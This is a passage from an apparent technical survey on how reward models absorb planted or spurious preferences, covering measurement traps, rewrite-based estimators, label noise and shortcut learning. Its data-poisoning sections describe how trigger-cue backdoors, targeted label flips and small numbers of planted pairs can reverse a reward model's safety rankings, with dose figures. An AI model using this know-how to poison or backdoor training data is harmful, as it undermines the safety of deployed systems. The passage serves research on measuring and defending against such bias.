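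A perfect reward model learns the bonus of 1. On a minimal pair the quality gap is zero, so the model gives the feature a probability of sigmoid(1), or 73%. Someone comparing 73% with 61% would report 12 points of amplification where there is none. The size of the mistake depends on how far apart the responses are in quality:

| Quality gap, in either direction | Labels favor the feature | Perfect reward model on minimal pairs |
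|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% + 23 points = 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 61% | 73% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |

When one response is far better, the bonus rarely changes the winner, and such pairs pull the direction rate toward 50%. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) describe a randomly assigned treatment that multiplies every patient's odds of an outcome by 10. The odds ratio for the whole group is only about 1.6 because patients' starting odds differ so much. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) with a fixed effect of 1, as here, the group-level effect shrinks toward zero as starting odds vary more. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) warn in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* that researchers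 can easily mistake this for confounding.

Real confounding can push the label rate the other way. If raters don't care about the feature, but the response that has it is better by 2 in 70% of pairs, that response will win 65% of the time. A perfect reward model would give the feature a 50% win rate on minimal pairs, so comparing the two rates would suggest attenuation.

Noncollapsibility also affects what a weak reward model learns. A model that couldn't judge quality at all would fit the labels best by matching the overall rate of 61%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.45 instead of the raters' 1. This is attenuation relative to the raters, but it comes from the model's poor judgment of quality, not from a weak response to the feature. A marker added after labeling avoids both problems, so in that case a direction rate of 70% does match a probability of 70% on minimal pairs.

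For natural features, the experimenter has to estimate each feature's weight in the labels with quality held fixed. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) does something like this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. It fits a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each chatbot a strength and each style feature a weight, with each feature measured as a normalized difference between the two answers. Length gets a weight of 0.249 and lists get 0.031. When length is left out, lists get 0.111, so most of their apparent appeal came from appearing in longer answers.

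A chatbot's strength is an average over all its answers, though, so it can't account for a particular answer being longer because it explains more. Because of this limit, which LMSYS acknowledges, 0.249 may be too high an estimate of how much people care about length itself.

### Making minimal pairs

For a marker, a short program can make the test pairs by adding the phrase to held-out responses. This also makes each response a few words longer, and "Yes, you are right." is an odd reply to someone who made no claim. Scoring the same responses with a neutral opening of similar length shows how much of the score gap any opening would produce.

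Changing a feature like verbosity or flattery requires rewriting the response, usually with a language model told to change only that feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such instructions to add a single bias to rejected responses while preserving their content and quality as much as possible.

Telling them apart is hard when a rewrite meant to change one feature also changes others. Bharadwaj and colleagues published a verbose rewrite of a sentence saying that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The rewrite adds examples of exercise, a duration of 30 minutes a day and the name of a stress hormone, so a rater could prefer it for the added information or dislike it for the jargon. Their example for lists isolates the feature much better, because both versions give the same three benefits and only one numbers them.

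### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to cancel some of these errors. In its example, the language model GPT-4o rewrites a movie review full of typos to change its sentiment. GPT-4o tends to fix typos even when told to change nothing else, so the difference in reward between the rewrite and the original includes the effect of the corrected spelling.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) adds another rewrite. The language model first changes the feature, then rewrites its own output to change the feature back. The experimenter discards the original and compares the rewards of the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so typos in the original no longer affect the comparison. The average difference over many responses is the estimated effect of the feature on the reward.

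The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. If both assumptions hold, the unwanted changes cancel on average, though not necessarily in every pair.

Reber and colleagues tested this in three partly artificial settings. In one, they added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should have almost no effect on the reward. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, and rewriting that version to begin with a vowel again also gave −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is therefore −2.0. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and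 the plain difference in average rewards both became more negative as they added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The next test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because length should barely affect its output. Reber and colleagues built eleven datasets of about 9,000 reviews each. Across these datasets, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The estimated effect of length changed a great deal under the plain comparison. It stayed near zero but drifted downward under the single rewrite, and stayed flat under the double rewrite. In a third test, with 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, they made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The estimated effect of helpfulness on the reward grew under the plain comparison but stayed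 much closer to constant under the double rewrite.

These tests show that rewriting twice protects against misleading correlations in the test data. They are weaker evidence that RATE gets the size of an effect right, which is needed to tell copying from amplification, because the true effect was about zero in two of the tests and unknown in the third. A planted marker could provide a better test, since the experimenter could insert it with a program, measure its effect on the reward exactly, and check whether RATE gives the same number.

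Some rewrites fail in ways that a second rewrite can't repair. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative again, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". In another case, the original respondent said they didn't understand the question, but the "positive" rewrite answered it. Changing length is a particular worry because lengthening tends to add information and shortening tends to remove it, so the unwanted change depends on the direction. Reber and colleagues say that judging the quality of rewrites ultimately requires reading them.

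The correction can still matter a lot. One short answer about computer drives scored 0.134, its longer rewrite 0.174, and the rewrite shortened again 0.163. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the apparent benefit of length from 0.040 to 0.010, perhaps because the original was untidy. Across several leading reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than plain comparisons did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This is a reason for caution about the high correlations between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues found, since those also came from natural responses.

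### A measurement protocol

For a marker added after labeling, the following steps avoid both traps:

1. Make the test pairs from held-out prompts before planting anything, and score them with a reward model trained on the unaltered data.
2. Count the marked winners and losers in each planted dataset and calculate the planted strength.
3. Train reward models at several direction rates, including 50%, with several seeds each.
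4. Check each model's calibration on held-out pairs without the marker, and rescale its rewards if necessary.
5. Score the original test pairs with every model, and plot the mean reward gap against the planted strength.

With faithful copying, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. A steeper line means amplification and a shallower one attenuation. The height of the line at zero strength shows any liking for the marker that didn't come from the planted labels. Here are four possible results:

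| Direction rate | Planted strength | Faithful copy | Copy plus an older liking | Amplification | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.55 | −1.27 | −0.42 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 1.10 |

If measured only at a 70% direction rate, an older liking (1.15) and amplification (1.27) would be hard to tell apart, because in both cases the marker has more weight in the model than in the labels. The excess grows with the planted strength only in the amplification column.

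Scores from before planting help identify a preference the model already had, but subtracting them from the later scores can mislead, which is also why the random-marker run was necessary. If the gap is 0.30 before planting and 0.85 after, it grew by only 0.55, yet the planted model matches its labels exactly. For features that the original labels already favor or disfavor, such as bold text or length, the experimenter should compare the change in the gap with the change in the ideal weight.

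Variation between seeds limits how small a difference the protocol can detect. Suppose three runs with a planted strength of 0.85 give gaps of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.10. Their average is 0.10 above the planted strength, but its standard error is about 0.09, so the difference isn't enough to claim amplification.

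## How much planted data does it take to bias a reward model?

A few hundred planted pairs can be enough to bias a reward model if nothing else in the data contradicts them. In one experiment on formatting, adding about 100 such pairs to a dataset of tens of thousands raised the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred lists from 51% to 71.5%. Random labeling errors do far less damage. Most reward models still rank most pairs correctly when 30% of their training labels are flipped at random.

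### Planting a liking for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with the 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback responses whose quality scores differed by more than 1.0. For their baseline, they deleted every pair containing the format under study. To plant a preference, they took chatbot answers that used bold text or lists, made a copy of each without the format, and added the two versions to the baseline data as a pair, with the formatted one as the chosen response. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch and tested them on 200 pairs per format, built the same way.

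| Added pairs, share of data | Approximate number | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

The numbers of pairs are calculated on the assumption that the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs. This is probably right, because the results are so close to round numbers.

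Adding more planted pairs affects the two formats differently. For lists, the first 100 pairs add 20.5 percentage points and the next 900 add 8. After the initial jump, growth is roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the number of pairs adding about 2 to 3.5 points. For bold text, the effect accelerates. The first 250 pairs add 8.5 points and the next 250 add 22. When Zhang and colleagues planted both preferences together, with 0.70% bold and 1.40% list pairs, the results were 83% for bold and 80% for lists, close to those for each format alone.

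With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points near 50% and 2.8 points near 80%. The small steps in the list column and the first step for bold could therefore be chance. The jump from 66% to 88% is too large to be chance, although it might have occurred at a different dose with a different training seed. Zhang and colleagues give only one result per dose, which doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

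These win rates don't measure how much extra reward the format earns. If the reward gap between the two copies is normally distributed, a win rate of 88% means an average gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, and 79.5% means about 0.8. The experiment also can't show whether the reward model amplifies the planted bias, because the format never loses in the training data and so the planted bias has no finite strength. It does show that a small number of pairs can shift the reward model a lot.

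### Why so few pairs are enough

None of the tens of thousands of baseline pairs contains the feature, so only the planted pairs affect the feature's weight, and they increase it.

Minimal pairs also shift the feature's weight more per example at the start of training. Each update is proportional to the model's remaining error on the pair. If the chosen response is better by 2 on the reward scale, a model that judges quality well already gives it an 88% chance of winning, which leaves an error of 12%. In a minimal pair, both responses have the same quality, so the model starts at 50% and can only reduce the loss by rewarding the feature. The initial update is therefore about four times as large.

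A simple model shows what dose curve to expect. Suppose each planted pair raises the feature's weight w by 0.01 times the remaining error, 1/(1 + e^w), and that w starts at zero. After n pairs,

w + e^w ≈ 1 + 0.01n

| Planted pairs | Weight w | Predicted chance that the feature wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 250 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 500 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 2.18 | 90% |
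| 10,000 | 4.57 | 99% |

The weight grows almost linearly at first, because the error stays near one half. Later it grows logarithmically, with each doubling of the dose adding only about 0.69, and the predicted chance of winning levels off near 100%. The same dose curve can therefore look linear, logarithmic or saturated, depending on which doses experimenters test and whether they measure the weight or the probability.

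The list results fit the later part of this pattern. The bold results don't, because they speed up and this model never does. They may speed up because a large network has to adjust several layers before it responds to a feature, and the early adjustments make the later ones more effective. With one run per dose, that is only a guess.

The formula doesn't include the size of the remaining dataset, which suggests that the number of planted pairs matters more than their share, provided the other pairs don't contain the feature. Suppose instead that the original data include 1,000 evenly matched pairs in which exactly one response uses lists, and lists win half of them. Adding 100 planted pairs that favor lists makes the count 600 wins to 500 losses, and the ideal weight is only log(1.2), or 0.18. With 10,000 original pairs of this kind, it would be 0.02. Zhang and colleagues' data had no such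 opposing pairs, so their results don't show how many planted pairs it would take to bias an ordinary dataset full of lists.

### Dose curves from data poisoning

Security researchers have measured similar curves while studying data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data on purpose. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained reward models on comparisons that favored the less harmful of two responses. In a fraction of the pairs, they added an artificial cue to the prompt and reversed the label. They then tested the reward models on about 2,200 pairs with the cue and measured how often the less harmful response still got the higher reward.

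| Share of pairs with the cue | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Without the cue, accuracy stayed between 73% and 77% at every dose, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change.

The curve flattens because few rankings are left to reverse. The smaller model agreed with the original labels on 73.3% of pairs before poisoning. If the cue reversed every one of its rankings, agreement would drop to 26.7%, and at a dose of 10% it was 27.2%. By the same calculation, the lowest dose, 212 pairs, had already produced about two thirds of the possible effect. The data don't cover doses below 0.5%, where most of the fall takes place. Between 0.5% and 5%, the smaller model's agreement falls roughly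 logarithmically, by an average of about 4 points each time the dose doubles, and beyond 5% the curve is nearly flat.

The reward gaps may keep growing after that. Rando and Tramèr found that with more planted data, the reward models scored the harmful response above the other by wider margins. Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect this growth.

A cue in the prompt is harder to learn than a marker in a response. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so any reward for the cue itself cancels out. The model has to learn to reverse its usual preference when the cue is present. A few hundred pairs are enough to teach this, which makes the results of Zhang and colleagues less surprising.

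Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, found a curve of a very different shape. They edited chosen responses to mention a particular name, such as Tesla, on prompts with a cue, and varied the share of edited pairs from 0.01% to 5%. They didn't train a separate reward model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs directly, and then counted how often its answers to prompts with the cue mentioned the name. For three models and two names, they fitted the formula

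log(frequency) = a × dose + b

Here the frequency grows exponentially with the dose. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41, with the dose written as a fraction. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no planted data, and each additional percentage point multiplies it by about 4.2. Across the six fits, the multiplier ranges from 1.8 to 6.2. The fits explain 71% to 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the frequency.

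Fu and colleagues call this relation log-linear, and Rando and Tramèr use the same term for their plots, but in the opposite sense. Rando and Tramèr plot the effect against the logarithm of the dose, so each doubling of the dose adds about the same effect, and each additional pair adds less than the one before. The formula of Fu and colleagues takes the logarithm of the effect instead, so each additional pair adds more.

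Exponential growth can't continue for long, because a frequency can't exceed 100%. For Llama-3-8B and the name Trump, the fitted formula gives 189% at a dose of 3%, while the measured increase was 86 percentage points. This fit explained only 71% of the variation. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the formula gives 6.5% at the same dose, while the measured increase was about 65 points. The fits are decent evidence that the effect accelerates at low doses, but they predict its size poorly at higher doses.

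The two studies' results differ partly because their measurements start from different baselines. An unbiased reward model is at 50% on a minimal pair, so adding 2 to the log-odds raises the chance that it prefers the answer with the feature to 88%. The same addition would raise a policy that mentions Tesla in 0.06% of its answers to only about 0.45%. Probability follows an S-shaped curve as log-odds increase, and the curve is steepest at 50% and looks exponential near zero, where the policy starts.

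Policies trained through a reward model also seem to need higher doses than the reward model itself. Rando and Tramèr's policies showed the reversed behavior only once the dose reached about 5%, ten times the dose that had reversed most of the reward model's rankings. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters and corrupted only the reward model's data. They found no meaningful effect on the policy even at 5%.

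### Random errors mostly cancel

These doses look tiny compared with the rate of ordinary labeling errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four backbones with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy.

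At the lower end of that range, 79%, a reward model that was right on 70% of pairs would be right on only 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only one of the sixteen combinations of dataset and backbone kept this little of its accuracy, and fourteen kept more than 88%.

A short calculation explains most of this. If the first response would win with probability p, and an experimenter flips a share ε of labels at random, it now wins with probability

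0.5 + (1 − 2ε) × (p − 0.5)

With 30% of labels flipped, a preference probability of 88% becomes 65%, 70% becomes 58%, and 12% becomes 35%. Every probability moves towards 50%, but none crosses it unless more than half of the labels are flipped. An ideal learner would therefore still rank every pair the same way at 30%, but with less confidence.

Shen and colleagues saw this loss of confidence. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual win rates, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the original reward model had been overconfident and the noise lowered its confidence.

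Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a set of 160,800 pairs and trained reward models on two backbones, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward margin between chosen and rejected responses, a measure of the model's confidence, shrank much faster. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

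Under the formula, an ideal learner's margin would halve at 25% when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, at about 20% when the quality gap is 2, and at about 15% when it is 3. DeBERTa's halving point is within this range. Gemma's is above it, which suggests that Gemma stayed more confident than its labels justified, although Wu estimated the halving point from a curve through only five doses.

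Random errors can still cause a bias indirectly. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random swaps weaken every pattern in the labels, including the correlation between length and the labels, so the increase must come from how the model learns. Wu attributes it to noisier labels pushing the model towards surface features, perhaps because length is easier to detect than quality.

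### Systematic errors add up

Suppose 10,000 evenly matched pairs each have a marker on exactly one response, and the marker wins 5,000 of them. Flipping 500 labels at random turns some wins into losses and about as many losses into wins, so the number of wins usually stays within 50 of 5,000. A typical deviation of 22 changes the marker's log-odds by less than 0.01. Flipping 500 pairs in which the marker lost instead brings the count to 5,500 wins and 4,500 losses, which raises the log-odds by 0.20. With 2,000 random flips, the typical deviation only doubles to 45, because it grows with the square root of the number of flips. The effect of systematic flips on the count grows in proportion to their number, so 2,000 of them produce 7,000 wins and 3,000 losses, and log-odds of 0.85.

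Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, compared random and targeted label flips at the same doses. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. For the targeted flips, they chose the pairs that, by their measure, did most to teach the model to prefer safe responses. The table shows each model's score on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

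| Labels flipped | 1B, random | 1B, targeted | 3B, random | 3B, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Random flips hardly changed the safety scores at any dose. Targeted flips lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points at 0.5% and by 21 points at 5%, so the first few hundred pairs again caused much of the drop. But the targeted flips barely changed scores on ordinary chat questions.

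The targeted flips in this comparison all point the same way, but they also fall on especially informative pairs, so direction may not explain the whole difference. The evidence on which pairs matter most is mixed. When Shi and colleagues chose pairs by the size of the reward gap, flipping 5% of the labels cut the smaller model's chat score from 89 to 58. Wu found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left the model mostly intact, while swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what it had learned. Rando and Tramèr found little difference between choosing the most harmful conversations and choosing at random.

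An error can also be systematic without biasing the model towards anything. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on ratings with seven steps, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and let it learn the boundaries between steps. When they shifted ratings by one step, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 whatever share of the ratings they shifted, up to all of them, compared with 0.84 for the original ratings. The model could compensate for the shift by moving the boundaries. Replacing 25% of the ratings with random ones also left the score about the same, and the model still learned something useful at 50%.

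The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they line up with a feature of the responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that a model's reliance on a spurious feature depends on the feature's average advantage in the data and its correlation with quality. For example, a rater who picks the longer answer when tired adds to the same bias every time, whereas picking at random mostly adds noise.

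### Do larger models need a different dose?

Three of these studies trained reward models of different sizes on the same data.

| Study | Measurement | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Accuracy with the cue, 0.5% dose | 42.5% (7B) | 45.1% (13B) |
| Shi and colleagues | Safety points lost, 0.5% targeted flips | 9.2 (1B) | 8.0 (3B) |
| Shi and colleagues | Safety points lost, 5% targeted flips | 20.5 (1B) | 19.7 (3B) |
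| Wu | Random swaps needed to halve the margin | 16.3% (86M) | 32.6% (2B) |

For systematic errors, model size makes almost no difference in this range. The gap in Wu's experiment is much larger, but DeBERTa and Gemma also differ in architecture and pretraining, so size may not be the reason. Shen and colleagues found a gap even between two models of the same size, which supports that doubt. With 30% of labels flipped in one dataset, Llama-2-7B kept 79% of its accuracy and its chat version kept 93%. The chat version's earlier training had included part of that dataset.

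Policies vary much more. Fu and colleagues tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 3% planted data. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in mentions of the planted names was 8 percentage points in the smallest model, 78 at 14 billion parameters and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. A model's family seems to matter at least as much as its size.

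The largest reward model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, so the flat pattern may not extend to much larger ones. Larger models are also often trained on larger datasets, so it matters whether the bias depends on the number of planted examples or their share of the data. In pretraining, the evidence favors the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The simple model of planted pairs predicts the same for reward models. The dose experiments on reward models didn't test this, because they kept the dataset about the same size and changed only the number of planted or flipped pairs. A test would plant the same 500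 pairs in datasets of, say, 20,000, 70,000 and 500,000 comparisons.

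## Why do some planted preferences take hold more easily than others?

Suppose an experimenter plants two preferences, each with a prevalence of 40% and a direction rate of 70%. One favors responses that open with "Sure, here is the response:", and the other favors responses with an even number of sentences. If neither feature is otherwise linked to quality, an ideal learner would give both a weight of 0.85. A real reward model would probably learn the phrase much sooner, because a few tokens in a fixed place are easier to detect than a count that depends on the whole text.

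In research on image classifiers, these two properties are called predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The direction rate sets a marker's predictivity. The marker's availability depends on its form and on the backbone, so it can't be determined by counting labels.

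### Controlling predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could change one property without the other. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Both numbers tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity is the chance that its sign matches the class. They fixed predictivity at 90% for the core feature and set it at or below 90% for the shortcut. Within each class, the two features had a correlation of 0.6.

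To set availability, they multiplied each number by a scale factor, placed it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and gave the network only the sum of the two resulting vectors. If the shortcut's factor is 64 times the core feature's, the shortcut accounts for most of the variation in the input but predicts the class no better than before.

After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 test points covering a grid of combinations of the two features, including many where the features disagreed. The reliance score is how closely the network's decisions follow the shortcut's sign minus how closely they follow the core feature's sign. Hermann and colleagues subtracted the score of an optimal linear classifier from this. When the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, that classifier weights the shortcut about 40% as heavily as the core feature.

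When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Purely linear networks showed little, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

A theoretical analysis of wide two-layer networks gives a rough rule for when the shortcut dominates. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's scale factor (its availability) and μ is its average distance from zero in each class, which grows with predictivity. Since μ is 1.28 for a core feature with 90% predictivity and 0.52 for a shortcut with 70%, the shortcut would need about 2.4 times the core feature's availability to dominate. That figure is only a guide because the proof relies on several approximations,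 including a small spread within each class.

The same thing happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features. When the circle was four times the square's size, a standard image network relied too much on the circle's color, even when it was less predictive than the square's. In photos of birds, networks relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would, and enlarging the bird or deleting parts of the background reduced this reliance. Backgrounds also influenced a network made a little more like a reward model, which was pretrained on other photos and then frozen, with only its last layer trained on the birds.

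### Amplification and dampening in image classifiers

Hall and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles planting a marker. They randomly split the categories of an image dataset into a positive and a negative class, then inverted positive images with probability 1/2 − ε and negative ones with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0.3, these rates are 20% and 80%, so knowing whether an image is inverted shifts the log-odds of its class up or down by 1.39.

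Their measure compares the share of inverted images that the network assigns to each class with the share in the labels, so it is subject to the ranking trap. An optimal classifier that could detect only the inversion would call every inverted image negative, when only 80% are labeled negative, and the measure would count the difference as 20 points of amplification. The results are therefore better evidence of how amplification changes with conditions than of how large it is.

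On Fashion MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, amplification was zero when the labels had no bias or complete bias. In between, it was positive and generally grew with the bias until the bias was nearly complete. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of objects and animals, complete bias led to dampening. A network trained only to detect inversion was right on all the clothing pictures but only 96% of the photos, and a classifier that sometimes misses a feature can't reproduce a perfect correlation with it.

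Hall and colleagues varied capacity by changing the networks' depth, width, and penalty on large weights. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity. They suggest that small networks can extract only the easy feature, while large ones extract both and use the inversion to make their predictions more confident. The penalty that minimized amplification was almost three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone wouldn't have found it.

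Training-set size had the opposite pattern, with the most amplification at intermediate sizes. With more data, the networks modeled the true relationship better. With very little, they seem to have overfitted and missed the planted pattern.

Amplification also changed a lot during training. It was strongest early on, when the networks had learned the inversion but not the objects, then declined and rose slightly at the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so the inversion was the label and the objects carried the bias, the networks dampened the bias early in training, but most of this dampening later disappeared.

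In their last and most relevant experiment, they blended two photos into each image, one that determined the label and one that was only correlated with it, and varied how visible each was. When the correlated photo was faint, the networks dampened the bias. As it became more visible than the other photo, the networks began to amplify the bias instead. This happened at each of three fixed levels of bias, so the same label statistics led to both results.

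### How learning speed distorts the weights

A small calculation shows how this could happen in a reward model. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ on an easy feature and a hard one, and the same response is ahead on both in 80% of pairs, a correlation of 0.6. Raters give each feature a weight of 0.5. The reward is a weighted sum, but the easy feature has four times the scale in the backbone's representation. Gradient descent then learns its weight 16 times as fast, because the scale affects both the size of each update and the effect of that update on the reward. Starting from zero, and treating the loss as quadratic, the weights develop as follows:

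| Training time (arbitrary units) | Weight on easy feature | Weight on hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both features affect the labels equally, but for most of training the model gives the easy one too much weight and the hard one too little. The extra weight on the easy feature substitutes for the hard feature, because the two usually favor the same response. Enough training corrects this in a linear model, but reward models often get only one or two passes through their data.

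In nonlinear networks, the distortion can outlast training, as the experiments with hidden features showed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer one explanation for why a common shortcut keeps its influence. They analyze a linear network trained on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that follow the shortcut. The network learns the directions of these large clusters faster. If the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

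w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m = 1, with 47.5% of the data in a cluster that follows the shortcut and 2.5% in one that contradicts it. If σ² is 0.01, their weights are 0.98 and 0.71. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.02, so the small cluster hardly counts. This imbalance is part of the best linear fit, so unlike the distortion in the table, it wouldn't go away with longer training.

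Lim and colleagues also measured availability in nonlinear networks, by how closely a set of labels matches the patterns the network learns fastest. In two photo datasets, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones, but this result is a bit circular because the team had found the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. In a cleaner test, they used pictures of digits with a patch in the corner, and the shortcut's availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 to 7 pixels across.

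The algorithm that updates a network's weights matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares such algorithms on digit images with one misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent recognized the digits better than those trained with a newer method called Muon. When the pixel was bright, the Muon networks did better, apparently because they learned the digit and the pixel at the same time instead of the dominant feature first.

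*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studies a form of linear regression and defines amplification differently from Hall and colleagues. Under its definition, a model amplifies bias if training it on two groups together makes the gap between their error rates wider than training a separate model for each. The theory predicts that in models with more parameters than training examples, amplification grows during training and then levels off. Hall and colleagues saw it peak early, but the two results may not conflict because they measure different things. A reward model could have equal error rates on responses with and without a marker and still give the marker too much weight. The theory supports the broader point that model size, regularization and training time interact, so changing one can have opposite effects in different setups.

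### From classifiers to language models

Most of these studies trained image classifiers, usually from scratch, and the theories cover simplified networks. None of the studies trained a reward model. The mechanism in the table should still apply to reward models, because Bradley-Terry training is also a kind of two-way classification, applied to the difference between two responses. The numbers and curves may not, because a backbone's pretraining affects which features it can easily extract.

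In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the role of pretraining. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa to classify sentences when two rules fit the labels equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or exceeds a certain number of words. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different labels.

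Versions with little pretraining strongly favored the superficial rules, even though separate tests showed that they could represent the grammatical features. The public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rules fairly regularly, even with few or no training examples in which the two kinds of rule disagreed. A backbone can therefore represent a feature long before it tends to use it, and a marker that dominates in one backbone may not dominate in another.

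Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, studied how much contrary evidence it takes to overcome a difference in availability. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue movie reviews positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively otherwise. In training, a spurious feature accompanied the target, except in a share of prompts where the spurious feature appeared alone. To measure how easy each feature was to extract, they trained a small classifier to detect it from the model's internal representations and calculated how many bits of information this took.

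The harder the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the more of these exceptions the model needed before it ignored the spurious feature. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, the exceptions had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. The models were policies, not reward models, and the features were in prompts instead of responses. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which training failed. Still, the results are good evidence that label statistics alone don't determine what a language model learns.

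### A planted preference for length

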